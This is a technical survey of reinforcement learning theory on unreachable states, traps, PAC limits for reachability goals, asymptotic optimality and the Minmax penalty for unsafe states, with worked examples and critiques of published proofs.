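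Planning only with the states visited so far would not solve the problem. Some unvisited states may be reachable, and a learner that ignored them could get stuck in a low-reward part of the environment, again with linear regret.

TUCRL, the modified algorithm from Fruit and colleagues, adds one rule to UCRL2. If by step t the agent has tried action a in state s more than about √(t/(SA)) times, TUCRL sets to zero the probability that a leads from s to any state the agent has not yet visited. In the cellar example, the threshold at step four million is about 580 attempts, so the algorithm rules out the door long before the agent has tried it a million times.

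The threshold rises with t, so the decision isn't final. By step 400 million it is about 5,800, and a door that the agent has tried only 1,000 times again counts as a possible way to the cellar. This helps if the transition was rare rather than impossible. The agent spends at most 2(√(S_C·A·T) + S_C·A) steps on actions below the threshold, where S_C is the number of states in the communicating part. For three rooms with three actions each, this bound is about 120,000 steps out of 400 million.

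With probability at least 1 − δ, TUCRL's regret in a weakly communicating MDP is of order

D_C·√(Γ·S_C·A·T·log(SAT/δ)) + D_C²·S³·A·log²(SAT/δ).

Here D_C is the diameter of the communicating part and Γ is the largest number of next states that any one action in that part can lead to. The bound does not depend on the diameter of the full MDP, which is infinite. The second term covers an early phase, which can be long, in which regret may grow linearly. With S = 20, A = 10 and D_C = 50, this term is above 10¹¹ even without its constant, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 10¹¹ steps.

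The theorem assumes the agent starts in the communicating part. Fruit and colleagues extend it to multichain MDPs, but only if the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. The pit example fails this condition because the agent can reach the pit from home but can't return. TUCRL therefore handles unreachable states but doesn't protect the agent from states it can't leave.

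In simulations, TUCRL behaved as the theory predicts. One test used the taxi problem, in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Its 500 states combine the position of the taxi, the position of the passenger and the destination, and 100 of these combinations can never occur. With all 500 states listed, UCRL2's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned. With the 100 impossible states removed, the two performed about equally well. SCAL, an efficient relative of REGAL that needs an upper bound on the bias span H, did better than TUCRL. All of them ran with much narrower confidence intervals than the proofs require, so the plots illustrate the algorithms' behaviour without testing the guarantee. (A version of REGAL that doesn't need H would also have covered unreachable states, but Fruit and colleagues found a serious flaw in its proof.)

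### The price of giving up a search

In a communicating MDP, regret can eventually grow as slowly as log T. Fruit and colleagues proved that when some states may be unreachable, a learner can't achieve this rate without first incurring linear regret for a very long time.

One example from the literature has two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent there. The other gives no reward but with probability ε moves the agent to the second state, where it can get a reward of 1 per step. The best policy is to keep trying the second action if ε is positive, however small, but if ε is zero, each attempt gives up a reward of 1/2 for nothing.

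Suppose that a learner's regret is at most C·log T when ε = 0. Then it can make only about 2C·log T attempts, on average, to reach the other state. If ε is positive but much smaller than 1/(2C·log T), those attempts will probably all fail, and the learner will behave just as it would with ε = 0. It will then lose about 1/2 at almost every step, because the state it has stopped trying to reach is worth reaching. Its regret therefore grows linearly until log T is comparable to the diameter, D = 1/ε. With D = 100 and C around 1, this linear phase lasts on the order of e¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The theorem shows that no learner can have logarithmic regret at ε = 0 and also get past the linear phase in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, even if it is given T in advance.

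TUCRL keeps checking, which gives it regret of order √T. In a simulation with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret stayed flat for long periods and jumped whenever the algorithm reopened the search, with longer and longer gaps between the jumps. SCAL's regret seemed to level off to logarithmic growth, but SCAL had been given a bound on H. If that bound is wrong, as it is here when ε is below 1/H, SCAL loses its guarantee. Fruit and colleagues argue that a guarantee that takes effect after a reasonable time is preferable to a stronger one that applies only in the distant limit.

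### Goals of the form "eventually reach the target"

A learner can miss an opportunity for a while and still satisfy a regret bound. In some tasks, all that matters is whether the agent ever reaches a target, so the value of a policy is the probability that it does. The difference between a rare event and an impossible one matters even more in these tasks.

Such a learner is usually expected to meet a probably-approximately-correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a policy whose reach probability is within ε of the best, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the MDP. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can do this in every MDP.

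The proof compares two environments that differ only in the names of the actions. In the first, "left" takes the agent from the start to the target with probability p, and "right" takes it to a dead end with probability p. Each action otherwise leaves the agent at the start. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles. In either environment, an agent that always picks the correct action reaches the target with probability 1, while one that always picks the other action never reaches it.

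Until the learner sees an exit from the start, the two environments look identical. The chance that N samples show no exit is at least (1 − p)^N. If that happens, the learner has to guess, and in one of the two environments it guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2. Its overall chance of failure there is at least (1 − p)^N/2, and keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because the learner doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough to be sure. This holds even if the learner has a simulator that can sample any action in any state.

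Yang and colleagues proved the same for the goal of never entering the dead end. They also considered every goal that can be expressed in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They showed that a PAC guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a trajectory meets the goal. For example, a guarantee is possible for staying out of unsafe states for 100 steps, but not for staying out of them forever. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently proved that some LTL goals admit no PAC algorithm.

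Discounting reward avoids the difficulty only by making the outcome matter less. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the target, γ is 0.99 and p is one in a million, the correct action has a value of about 0.0001, because the agent will probably arrive after the reward has lost nearly all its weight. Both actions are within 0.0001 of the optimum, so the learner satisfies the discounted guarantee by choosing either one, which doesn't help a designer who needs the agent to arrive.

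The obstacle also appears in experiments. Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on the mirrored pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and counted the samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell. Someone using such an algorithm doesn't know p, so they can't tell whether it has run long enough.

### Restoring the guarantee with a limit on length

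Extra knowledge about the environment can make the problem learnable again. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, about 3,000 attempts at an action without an exit are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the action has none. Knowing which transitions are possible, without their probabilities, is also enough. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, object that a learner facing an unknown environment has no basis for such assumptions, and instead ask the designer for a limit on how long a successful run should take.

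The limit applies to a quantity that they call the expected conditional distance. It is the average number of steps to the target, where a run that never gets there counts as zero:

ECD(π) = Σ k · P(π first reaches the target at step k), summing over k.

In the pit example, the policy "go out, then climb" reaches the ridge in two steps with probability 0.9, so its expected conditional distance is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but its expected hitting time is infinite. The expected conditional distance of an MDP is the smallest value of this distance among the policies with the highest reach probability.

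A limit ℓ on this quantity lets the learner stop waiting after a fixed number of steps. If a policy's expected conditional distance is at most ℓ, it arrives after step 4ℓ/ε with probability at most ε/4. With ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the learner can ignore everything after step 4,000 and miss an arrival in at most 2.5% of runs. The algorithm needs a simulator that it can reset to the start, and proceeds as follows.

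1. Sample every action in the starting state many times and estimate where each one leads.
2. In the estimated model, look for an unexplored state that some policy reaches within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7S). Use that policy to go there repeatedly, and sample the actions there too.
3. Stop exploring when no such state remains.
4. In the estimated model, compute a policy with nearly the highest reach probability among those whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ.

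The algorithm can skip the remaining states because a policy that had to pass through them to reach the target with probability ε/3 or more would exceed the limit ℓ.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is of order S⁶·A·ℓ³/ε⁶. This bound is polynomial, but with 20 states, 10 actions, ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.1 it is about 8 × 10¹⁹ before constants. Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. Svoboda and colleagues describe an MDP in which the agent needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach the only state where it has a choice, and until then the learner can only guess which action is right. They also show that the distance can be enormous even in a simple MDP. In a chain of 20 states where each step succeeds with probability 0.1 and a failure sends the agent back to the start, the distance is at least 10¹⁹ steps.

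The designer chooses ℓ, so the guarantee holds in every environment. But it compares the learner only with policies that meet the limit, so the learner is near the true optimum only if ℓ is at least the MDP's own expected conditional distance. In the mirrored pair with p at one in a million, that distance is a million steps. If the designer picks ℓ = 100, the best policy within the limit tries the correct action about 14,000 times, then switches to the other one, and so reaches the target with a probability of about 1.4%. With ε = 0.1, even a policy that never reaches the target would count as near-optimal. The designer therefore still has to know or guess how long the task takes.

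### Correct eventually, without knowing when

A learner can also do without a deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2^(−k), and it aims for an error and a failure probability of at most 2^(−k) each. The assumption may be false in early stages, but 2^(−k) eventually falls below the smallest transition probability in the MDP, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee.

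A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a gap between the best reach probability and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any near-optimal policy is optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies.

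The learner can't determine when it has passed that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown probabilities. The general lower bound on the gap is too small to help. With 20 states, 10 actions and transition probabilities in whole tenths, it is about 10⁻⁵³², and the permitted error falls to this level only around stage 1,770. In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the algorithm needed far fewer stages, settling on its final policy at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers problem, it had the right policy long before its upper and lower bounds on the reach probability began to converge, around stage 16.

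The algorithm builds a model of the environment, and Palasamudram and colleagues name model-free learning as the next step. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies model-free learning for MDPs without end components.

### Heaven or Hell

So far the learner could return to the start after each failure, but the decisive event might be too rare to observe. When the learner can't leave a state, the decisive event may be certain to happen immediately, but the learner sees it only once because it can't go back.

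A trap is a set of states that no policy can leave and where the attainable reward is lower. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate why traps make learning difficult. At the first step, one action leads permanently to a high-reward state and the other to a low-reward state. The proof uses two versions of this problem, with the outcomes of the two actions swapped between them.

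| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "left" at the first step | 1 per step for ever | 0 per step for ever |
| "right" at the first step | 0 per step for ever | 1 per step for ever |
| expected regret of a learner that picks "left" with probability q | (1 − q)·T | q·T |

The learner makes its choice before it has observed anything, so q is the same in both environments. The two expected regrets add up to T, and at least one of them must therefore be T/2 or more. A fair coin achieves exactly T/2 in both, and no learner can improve on this in the worse of the two, however much computing power it has. (If the first step pays nothing either way, as in the version by Plaut and colleagues, the wrong choice costs T − 1 and the bound becomes (T − 1)/2.)

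Adding a third action that leaves the agent at the start and gives a reward of 1/2 doesn't reduce the total regret across the two environments. A learner that waits for k steps and then chooses has regret k/2 in each environment while it waits, plus a total of T − k across the two afterwards, so the regrets still add up to T. A learner that always waits is certain to avoid the trap, but it has regret T/2 in each environment, so it can't also be sure of a high reward.

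The bound grows linearly in T, as does the worst possible learner's regret. Regret of T/2 means losing half of the attainable reward per step for as long as the process runs. Diameter-based bounds avoid linear regret because they assume the learner can always return to states it has left. Without that assumption, according to Plaut and colleagues, an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk it.

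### Resets and recoverable errors

The most common approach is to assume that the problem doesn't arise. If someone returns the agent to the start every 100 steps, Heaven or Hell becomes easy. The learner guesses in the first episode, loses 100 with probability 1/2, and knows the correct choice from then on. Its total expected regret is 50, however long it runs.

Resets also limit the time lost in the pit. With a reset every 100 steps, UCRL2's 16 or so early falls waste at most 1,600 steps, about as many as with the ladder that works 1% of the time. According to Fruit and colleagues, unreachable states also cause no problems for learners with a known fixed horizon, because these learners explore only what the agent can reach before the next reset.

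A reset helps only if it undoes the damage, and outside a simulator it often can't. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. They argue that training an agent in a laboratory where every error is recoverable, before putting it to work, doesn't remove the problem. A sufficiently general agent, they say, will still meet new situations after its release, and models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar ones.

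Methods built on a simplifying assumption often still work reasonably well when the assumption is slightly false. An algorithm that expects Gaussian noise, for example, usually does only a little worse with real noise. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that recoverability is a different kind of assumption. A learner that relies on it takes no account of catastrophic failures, so those are the failures to expect where the assumption is false. The assumption that an MDP is communicating has the same weakness.

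### Judging an agent only from where it stands

Another response is to use a weaker standard than regret, which compares the learner with an agent that made no mistakes from the beginning. One can instead ask whether the learner eventually does as well as any agent could from the learner's present position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) formalizes this in two ways. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward attainable after a history h, and let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward that the learner's policy π attains after h, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

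- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V^π tends to 0 along its own history, in every environment of a given class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V^π over time tends to 0. It may then go on making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they become rare enough.

An agent in a trap satisfies both. In the pit example, every policy earns nothing after a fall, so V* and V^π are both 0 and the agent is behaving optimally. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that walks into a "hell" it can't leave counts as optimal, and they see this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

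Even this standard is hard to meet when the class of environments is large. Lattimore and Hutter considered all deterministic computable environments, those whose responses a program could produce. These need not be finite MDPs, since the response can depend on the entire history. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class when the discount function is computable.

The proof again uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 per step forever. The policy never makes a run that long, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

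This argument needs a policy whose future choices are fixed, so that the second environment can begin to differ at the right moment. It does not apply to a policy that explores at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already proved that a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists, under a condition on the discounting.

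### What asymptotic optimality does to the agent

Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent destroys itself if it keeps having the opportunity. Their theorem applies to any event E, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed course of action, lasting k steps, would cause E with probability above some fixed ε > 0. If the agent acts in an environment where rewards don't approach the maximum for ever, then with probability 1 either E happens or E stops being accessible in this sense.

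The main step is a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent tries every course of action infinitely often, provided the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose the agent followed some course only n times, although it kept having the opportunity. Another computable environment matches the real one until the agent follows this course for the (n+1)th time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes that attempt in the second one either. The best attainable value there is 1 at every such opportunity, but the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, which has to hold in every computable environment.

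The theorem follows because the agent escapes E with probability at most 1 − ε each time it follows the dangerous course of action. The chance that it escapes every time in n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. For ε = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this chance is below 1 in 20,000.

The pit example with γ = 0.999 shows how far strong asymptotic optimality can be from sensible behaviour. With so little discounting, an agent that knew the environment would never climb. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent returns to the field every second step but must still climb infinitely often, because it can never rule out that the next climb will have a much better result. Each climb has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, so the agent eventually falls in with probability 1, after which it counts as optimal.

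A slightly weaker conclusion holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens, or opportunities for it stop making up a positive share of all time steps.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when destruction is no longer accessible to it. They reason that a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself, so losing every such way would mean losing most of its powers. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The theorem also allows for a harmless case, in which someone fences off the pit and the agent loses nothing it needed.

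Researchers already knew that learners designed for low regret fall into traps. The new result is stronger because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, yet meeting the requirement still leads it into the trap. The proof assumes that the class of environments the agent must master includes the one in which one more attempt makes maximum reward reachable. A designer with grounds for excluding such environments can let the agent stop trying.

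A Bayesian agent can stop exploring for a similar reason. AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward.

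At the first step, the second action has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the first, so it is worth trying. Suppose the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing. The agent is then about 99% sure that the second action never gives a reward, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. If the second action starts to give rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out and gets half the reward it could from then on. If the second action were a climb above a pit, the same reasoning would keep the agent out of the pit. Whether the agent stops in time depends on its prior and on what it has seen.

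## How diameter and controllability set the penalty for unsafe states

A designer who already knows that the pit is unsafe can give a large negative reward for entering it instead of relying on the agent's prior. Designers often pick such penalties by hand, but they are difficult to set well. If the penalty is too mild, the best policy may allow avoidable accidents, and if it is very harsh, learning may take longer.

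In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) asked how large the penalty for unsafe states must be for every optimal policy to minimize the chance of entering one. Their answer uses the environment's diameter, which is the longest time a run can take on average, and its controllability, which is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. They prefer improving the reward to adding a constraint because a constraint needs a cost function, which can be as hard to design as the reward. A penalty that depends only on the environment and the range of the rewards would also need no retuning when the task changes.

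### Choosing between ways to finish

Nangue Tasse and colleagues analyze stochastic shortest path problems in which some terminal states are goals and others are unsafe. Rewards add up without discounting and may be negative. Much like Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, they assume that never reaching a terminal state is infinitely bad, so every optimal policy is proper. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it ends in an unsafe state with the lowest probability that any proper policy achieves.

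The pit example fits this setting if the ridge is terminal as well as the pit, so that the agent can finish only by climbing. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the pit, which gives r. Walking back and forth forever gives a total reward of minus infinity, so the agent climbs even if r is minus one million. The penalty can affect how the agent finishes, but not whether it tries.

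We now add a ten-step path from the field round to the ridge. On the last step, the agent slips into the pit with probability 0.09.

| Route from the field | Steps | Chance of ending in the pit | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb | 1 | 0.10 | −0.9 + 0.1r |
| path | 10 | 0.09 | −9.91 + 0.09r |

The path is one percentage point safer than climbing but takes nine more steps. With a step cost of 1, the two totals are equal at r = −901, so the agent takes the path only if the penalty is harsher than that. At −500, climbing is still optimal. The penalty has to be large because climbing saves a lot of time and is only slightly less safe.

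### Termination diameter

Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the "diameter" of an MDP as the longest expected time to reach a terminal state, over all starting states and all proper policies:

termination diameter = max over s ( max over proper policies π of E[steps from s to a terminal state under π] ).

In the pit example with the path, it is 11 steps: one from home to the field and ten along the path.

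The diameter D, which uses the fastest policy for each pair of states, can't replace the termination diameter. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so D is infinite in every problem of this kind with more than one state, while the termination diameter is finite.

The termination diameter can still be very large, because a proper policy may be very slow to reach an exit. Consider a corridor of five squares with an exit at one end, where 25% of the time the agent's chosen move is replaced by a random one of the four compass directions. Starting from the far end, an agent that heads for the exit gets out in about 6.6 steps on average. An agent that always heads away from the exit takes about 536,000 steps, but its policy is still proper because the random moves eventually take it out.

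The definition allows only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. Without this restriction, the termination diameter would often be infinite. For example, an agent in the field could choose at random between going home and climbing, with a tiny probability of climbing. It would be sure to finish eventually, but its expected time to do so would grow without limit as that probability shrank.

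### Controllability

Write P_s(safe | π) for the probability that policy π, starting in s, ends in a safe terminal state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define controllability as

C = min over π₁ ≠ π₂ ( max over s of | P_s(safe | π₁) − P_s(safe | π₂) | ),

where both policies are deterministic and proper. For each pair of policies, the definition takes the starting state where their safety differs most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. In the pit example with the path, there are only two proper policies, and C is 0.01.

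Read literally, the definition gives C = 0 whenever two policies are equally safe. This happens in almost any environment with a choice that has no effect on safety, such as two equally harmless ways round a table. It even happens in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' own example of the definition, where the two actions in one state do the same thing. They leave out such duplicates when they calculate C, so the definition has to mean the smallest non-zero difference. With this reading, C is 1 in a deterministic environment with deterministic policies, because each policy ends safely from a given state either always or never.

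C can be small even when the agent has great influence over its environment, although its name and the paper's description both suggest that it measures that influence. Suppose one decision determines whether the agent lives or dies, and another, made elsewhere, changes its chance of survival by 0.001. Two policies that differ only in the second decision can bring C down to 0.001, however important the first is.

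### The Minmax penalty

Let R_MIN and R_MAX be the lowest and highest rewards for an ordinary step. The Minmax penalty is

min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · termination diameter / C }.

Any reward below this value at the unsafe states makes every optimal policy safe, provided R_MIN ≤ 0 ≤ R_MAX. This follows from comparing a policy that is as safe as possible from every state with one that is less safe somewhere. Both policies start in the state where their safety differs most, so the difference is at least C.

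1. Leaving out the penalty, the less safe policy collects at most R_MAX times the termination diameter and the safe one collects at least R_MIN times it, so the less safe policy gains at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) · termination diameter.
2. The less safe policy enters an unsafe state more often by a probability of at least C, so it loses at least C times the size of the penalty.
3. If the penalty is larger than (R_MAX − R_MIN) · termination diameter / C, the loss exceeds the gain, and the less safe policy can't be optimal.

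In the pit example with the path, R_MIN is −1, R_MAX is 0, the termination diameter is 11 and C is 0.01, which gives a Minmax penalty of −1,100. The true threshold is −901, so the penalty is large enough and exceeds the threshold by only about 22%.

The same argument helps a designer who doesn't know C. If the penalty has size |r|, an optimal policy's chance of an accident exceeds the minimum by at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) · termination diameter / |r|. The designer needs C only to choose a penalty that removes this excess entirely. For example, with a termination diameter of 11 and a reward range of 1, a penalty of −1,100 keeps the excess within one percentage point, whatever C is.

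*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) had already derived a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments with discounted rewards. Its condition depends on how many steps can pass between an unsafe action and the accident it makes unavoidable. C does not affect the penalty in a deterministic environment.

A designer who cared only about the guarantee could skip these calculations and set the penalty at minus a billion. Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that harsh penalties slow learning, and their experiments on small problems support this, but a harsher penalty can sometimes speed learning up. With r = −1,100, the path beats climbing by only 2 units of expected reward, while the outcome of a single run varies by hundreds. A learner would need about 210,000 tries of each route before the difference was twice its standard error. With r = −11,000, about 8,200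 tries of each would be enough, because the gap in expected reward between the routes is larger.

### Where the theorem claims too much

The theorem omits the condition R_MIN ≤ 0 ≤ R_MAX, but the argument depends on it. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, so that R_MIN and R_MAX are both −1. The second term of the formula is then 0, and the Minmax penalty is −1. If the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away, a penalty of −1.5 is harsher than the formula requires, yet the agent still prefers the unsafe state because reaching the goal gives a total reward of −2. Step 1 of the argument fails because, when all rewards are negative, a policy that finishes quickly can collect more than R_MAX times the termination diameter. Widening the range of rewards to include 0 fixes this. The second term is then never above R_MIN, so the "min" in the formula has no effect.

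A more serious problem is that the other half of the theorem fails for some tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty milder than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. If this were true, the formula would give the exact threshold. But when a task's rewards make the safest route the most attractive one, the agent takes it with hardly any penalty.

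The statement also fails in the paper's introductory example, the chain-walk, with the paper's own rewards. This MDP has four states, two actions and a parameter p that controls the randomness.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | a₁ | s₂ with probability 1 − p, s₁ with probability p |
| s₀ (start) | a₂ | s₁ with probability 1 − p, s₂ with probability p |
| s₂ | either | s₃ with probability 1 − p, otherwise the agent stays in s₂ |
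| s₁ | either | terminal and unsafe |
| s₃ | either | terminal, the goal |

The agent gets a reward of −1 at each step until it finishes, except that entering s₁ gives the penalty r. After finishing, it gets 0, so R_MIN is −1 and R_MAX is 0.

Moving from s₀ to s₂ gives a reward of −1, and getting from s₂ to the goal takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average, each with a reward of −1. The safe outcome is therefore worth −1 − 1/(1 − p) on average, and the unsafe one is worth r. The two actions differ only in how likely they make each outcome, so the true threshold for r is −1 − 1/(1 − p). The agent chooses the action that favours the safe outcome exactly when r is below this threshold.

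For the formula, C is |1 − 2p| and the termination diameter is 2 or 1/(1 − p), whichever is larger.

| p | Termination diameter | C | Minmax penalty | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 | −11 |

With p = 0.25, the optimal policy is already as safe as possible at a penalty of −3, which is milder than the formula's −4. (With p = 0.9, the actions' roles are reversed and a₂ is safer.) The formula always gives a sufficient penalty here, but it is exact only at p = 0.

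The formula also fails as the threshold for the least favourable rewards, which matters because the designer wants a penalty that works for every task. At p = 0.25, the least favourable choice of rewards between −1 and 0 gives the first step to s₂ a reward of 0 under a₂ and a negative reward under a₁. The threshold is then about −2.83, still well short of −4. The mistake in the proof is a sign error. At one step, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace a difference between two accident probabilities with C, which is positive, although their assumption that the optimal policy is safe means that the difference can't be positive.

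Based on the chain-walk, they also suggested that controllability may matter more than termination diameter. When they tried penalties based on only one of the two quantities, −1/C was enough to make the optimal policy safe for p near 0.5, while a penalty of minus the termination diameter did worse. However, the true threshold near p = 0.5 is only about −3, and −1/C works there because C approaches 0, which makes the penalty far larger than necessary. When p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.63, −1/C is too mild.

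In the chain-walk, the true threshold does not depend on C because the less safe action gains less reward as it becomes less dangerous. The path round the pit has no such offset. It lowers the agent's risk by one percentage point but takes nine extra steps, and a penalty of −11, based on the termination diameter alone, would be about eighty times too mild.

### From an exact formula to bounds

Nangue Tasse and colleagues later weakened the claim. In a conference poster for *ROSARL*, they define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task's rewards, and bound it below and above using termination diameter and controllability. Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), also uses bounds and examines how they change in a chain-walk with two separate randomness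 parameters.

The poster adds a theorem that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. The termination diameter is similarly hard to compute. In a deterministic environment, a policy that depends only on the current state can't visit a state twice and still finish, because it would repeat the same loop forever. The termination diameter is therefore the length of the longest route to a terminal state that never revisits a state, and finding the longest such route in a graph is known to be NP-hard. Computing D is easier because it requires only shortest routes.

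The poster also includes a theorem that an agent can learn the termination diameter and C by policy evaluation, which means estimating how each policy performs. This is possible in principle, but with 20 states and 10 actions there are 10²⁰ deterministic policies, too many for an agent to evaluate one at a time.

### Estimating the penalty from learned values

The practical algorithm in the 2023 paper does not need the diameter or the controllability C. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate V(s) of the total future reward from each state. R_MIN times the termination diameter is a lower limit on what a run can earn before any penalty, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace it with the lowest value estimate, V_MIN. They replace R_MAX times the termination diameter with the highest value estimate, V_MAX, and set C to 1. The learner starts with R_MIN, R_MAX, V_MIN and V_MAX at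 0 and does the following after each step:

1. Lower R_MIN or raise R_MAX if the reward just received lies outside the range so far.
2. Lower V_MIN to R_MIN or to the value estimate of the current state, if either is lower. Raise V_MAX in the same way.
3. Set the penalty to V_MIN − V_MAX, or to R_MIN if that is lower.
4. If the agent has just entered an unsafe state, replace the reward with the penalty.
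5. Update the policy and the value estimates as usual.

The method has no extra setting to tune and works with any learning algorithm that estimates values, but it loses the guarantee for more than one reason.

Setting C to 1 means ignoring how small a difference in safety can be. In the pit example with the path, exact value estimates give a penalty of about −9.8, but the agent needs a penalty of −901 to choose the path. The agent therefore climbs, and falls 10% of the time instead of 9%. This loss is small, since differences in safety that need a very harsh penalty are often small, but the algorithm doesn't limit the loss in general.

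The value estimates can also be poor substitutes for the termination diameter, because they describe the policy the agent is learning, not the slowest policy. In the deterministic chain-walk (p = 0), the method fails even though C is 1. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action in every state and takes the highest estimate as the state's value. All estimates start at 0. Going straight to the unsafe state gives a return of −1, so the values of the start state and s₂ never fall below −1, and the penalty stays at −1. Reaching the goal gives a return of −2, so the agent learns to enter the unsafe state every time. With p = 0.25 and exact values, the penalty falls slowly towards the true threshold of −2.33 but never crosses it, though noisy estimates could make it cross.

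Tasks with a positive reward at the goal are much more favourable. This reward raises V_MAX, makes the penalty harsher, and makes the safe route more attractive.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the penalty corrects itself in random environments, because each accident lowers the value estimates and so makes the next penalty harsher. This feedback exists, but it responds to danger, not to C. Suppose the highest state value is 1, and from the most dangerous state the agent has an accident with probability f and otherwise gets no reward. The penalty then settles at −1/(1 − f), which is −2 for f = 0.5 and −10 for f = 0.9. If an accident is certain from some state the agent keeps visiting, the penalty never stops growing.

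### Tests in a lava gridworld

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a small grid in which an agent has to walk round a wall to a goal and keep out of a square of lava. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With a given slip probability, a random action replaces the one it chose. They used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, let the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, and averaged over 70 runs. (The paper gives a length of 10,000 episodes per run, though its learning curves extend to 100,000.)

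An experiment with a slip probability of 0.25 compared fixed penalties between −5 and 0 with the penalty the agent learned. Mild penalties produced policies that ended many episodes early in the lava. Harsh penalties produced safer policies but took longer to converge. The learned penalty lay between these extremes and balanced safety and convergence speed well.

The paper then compares slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Without slips, a fairly small penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. With more slips, the agent learned a harsher penalty and took longer, safer routes. It also failed more often, which the paper attributes to the start being right beside the lava.

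All the learned penalties were roughly between −1 and −3. The Minmax formula would give a penalty of a completely different size, because a policy that walks into a far corner of a slippery grid can take an extremely long time to finish, as in the corridor. So the experiment supports the algorithm as a rule of thumb but hardly tests the formula behind it. The grid is small enough for value iteration to compute the lowest achievable failure rate at each slip probability, but the paper doesn't report it. Without that figure, readers can't distinguish unavoidable failures from those caused by too mild a penalty.

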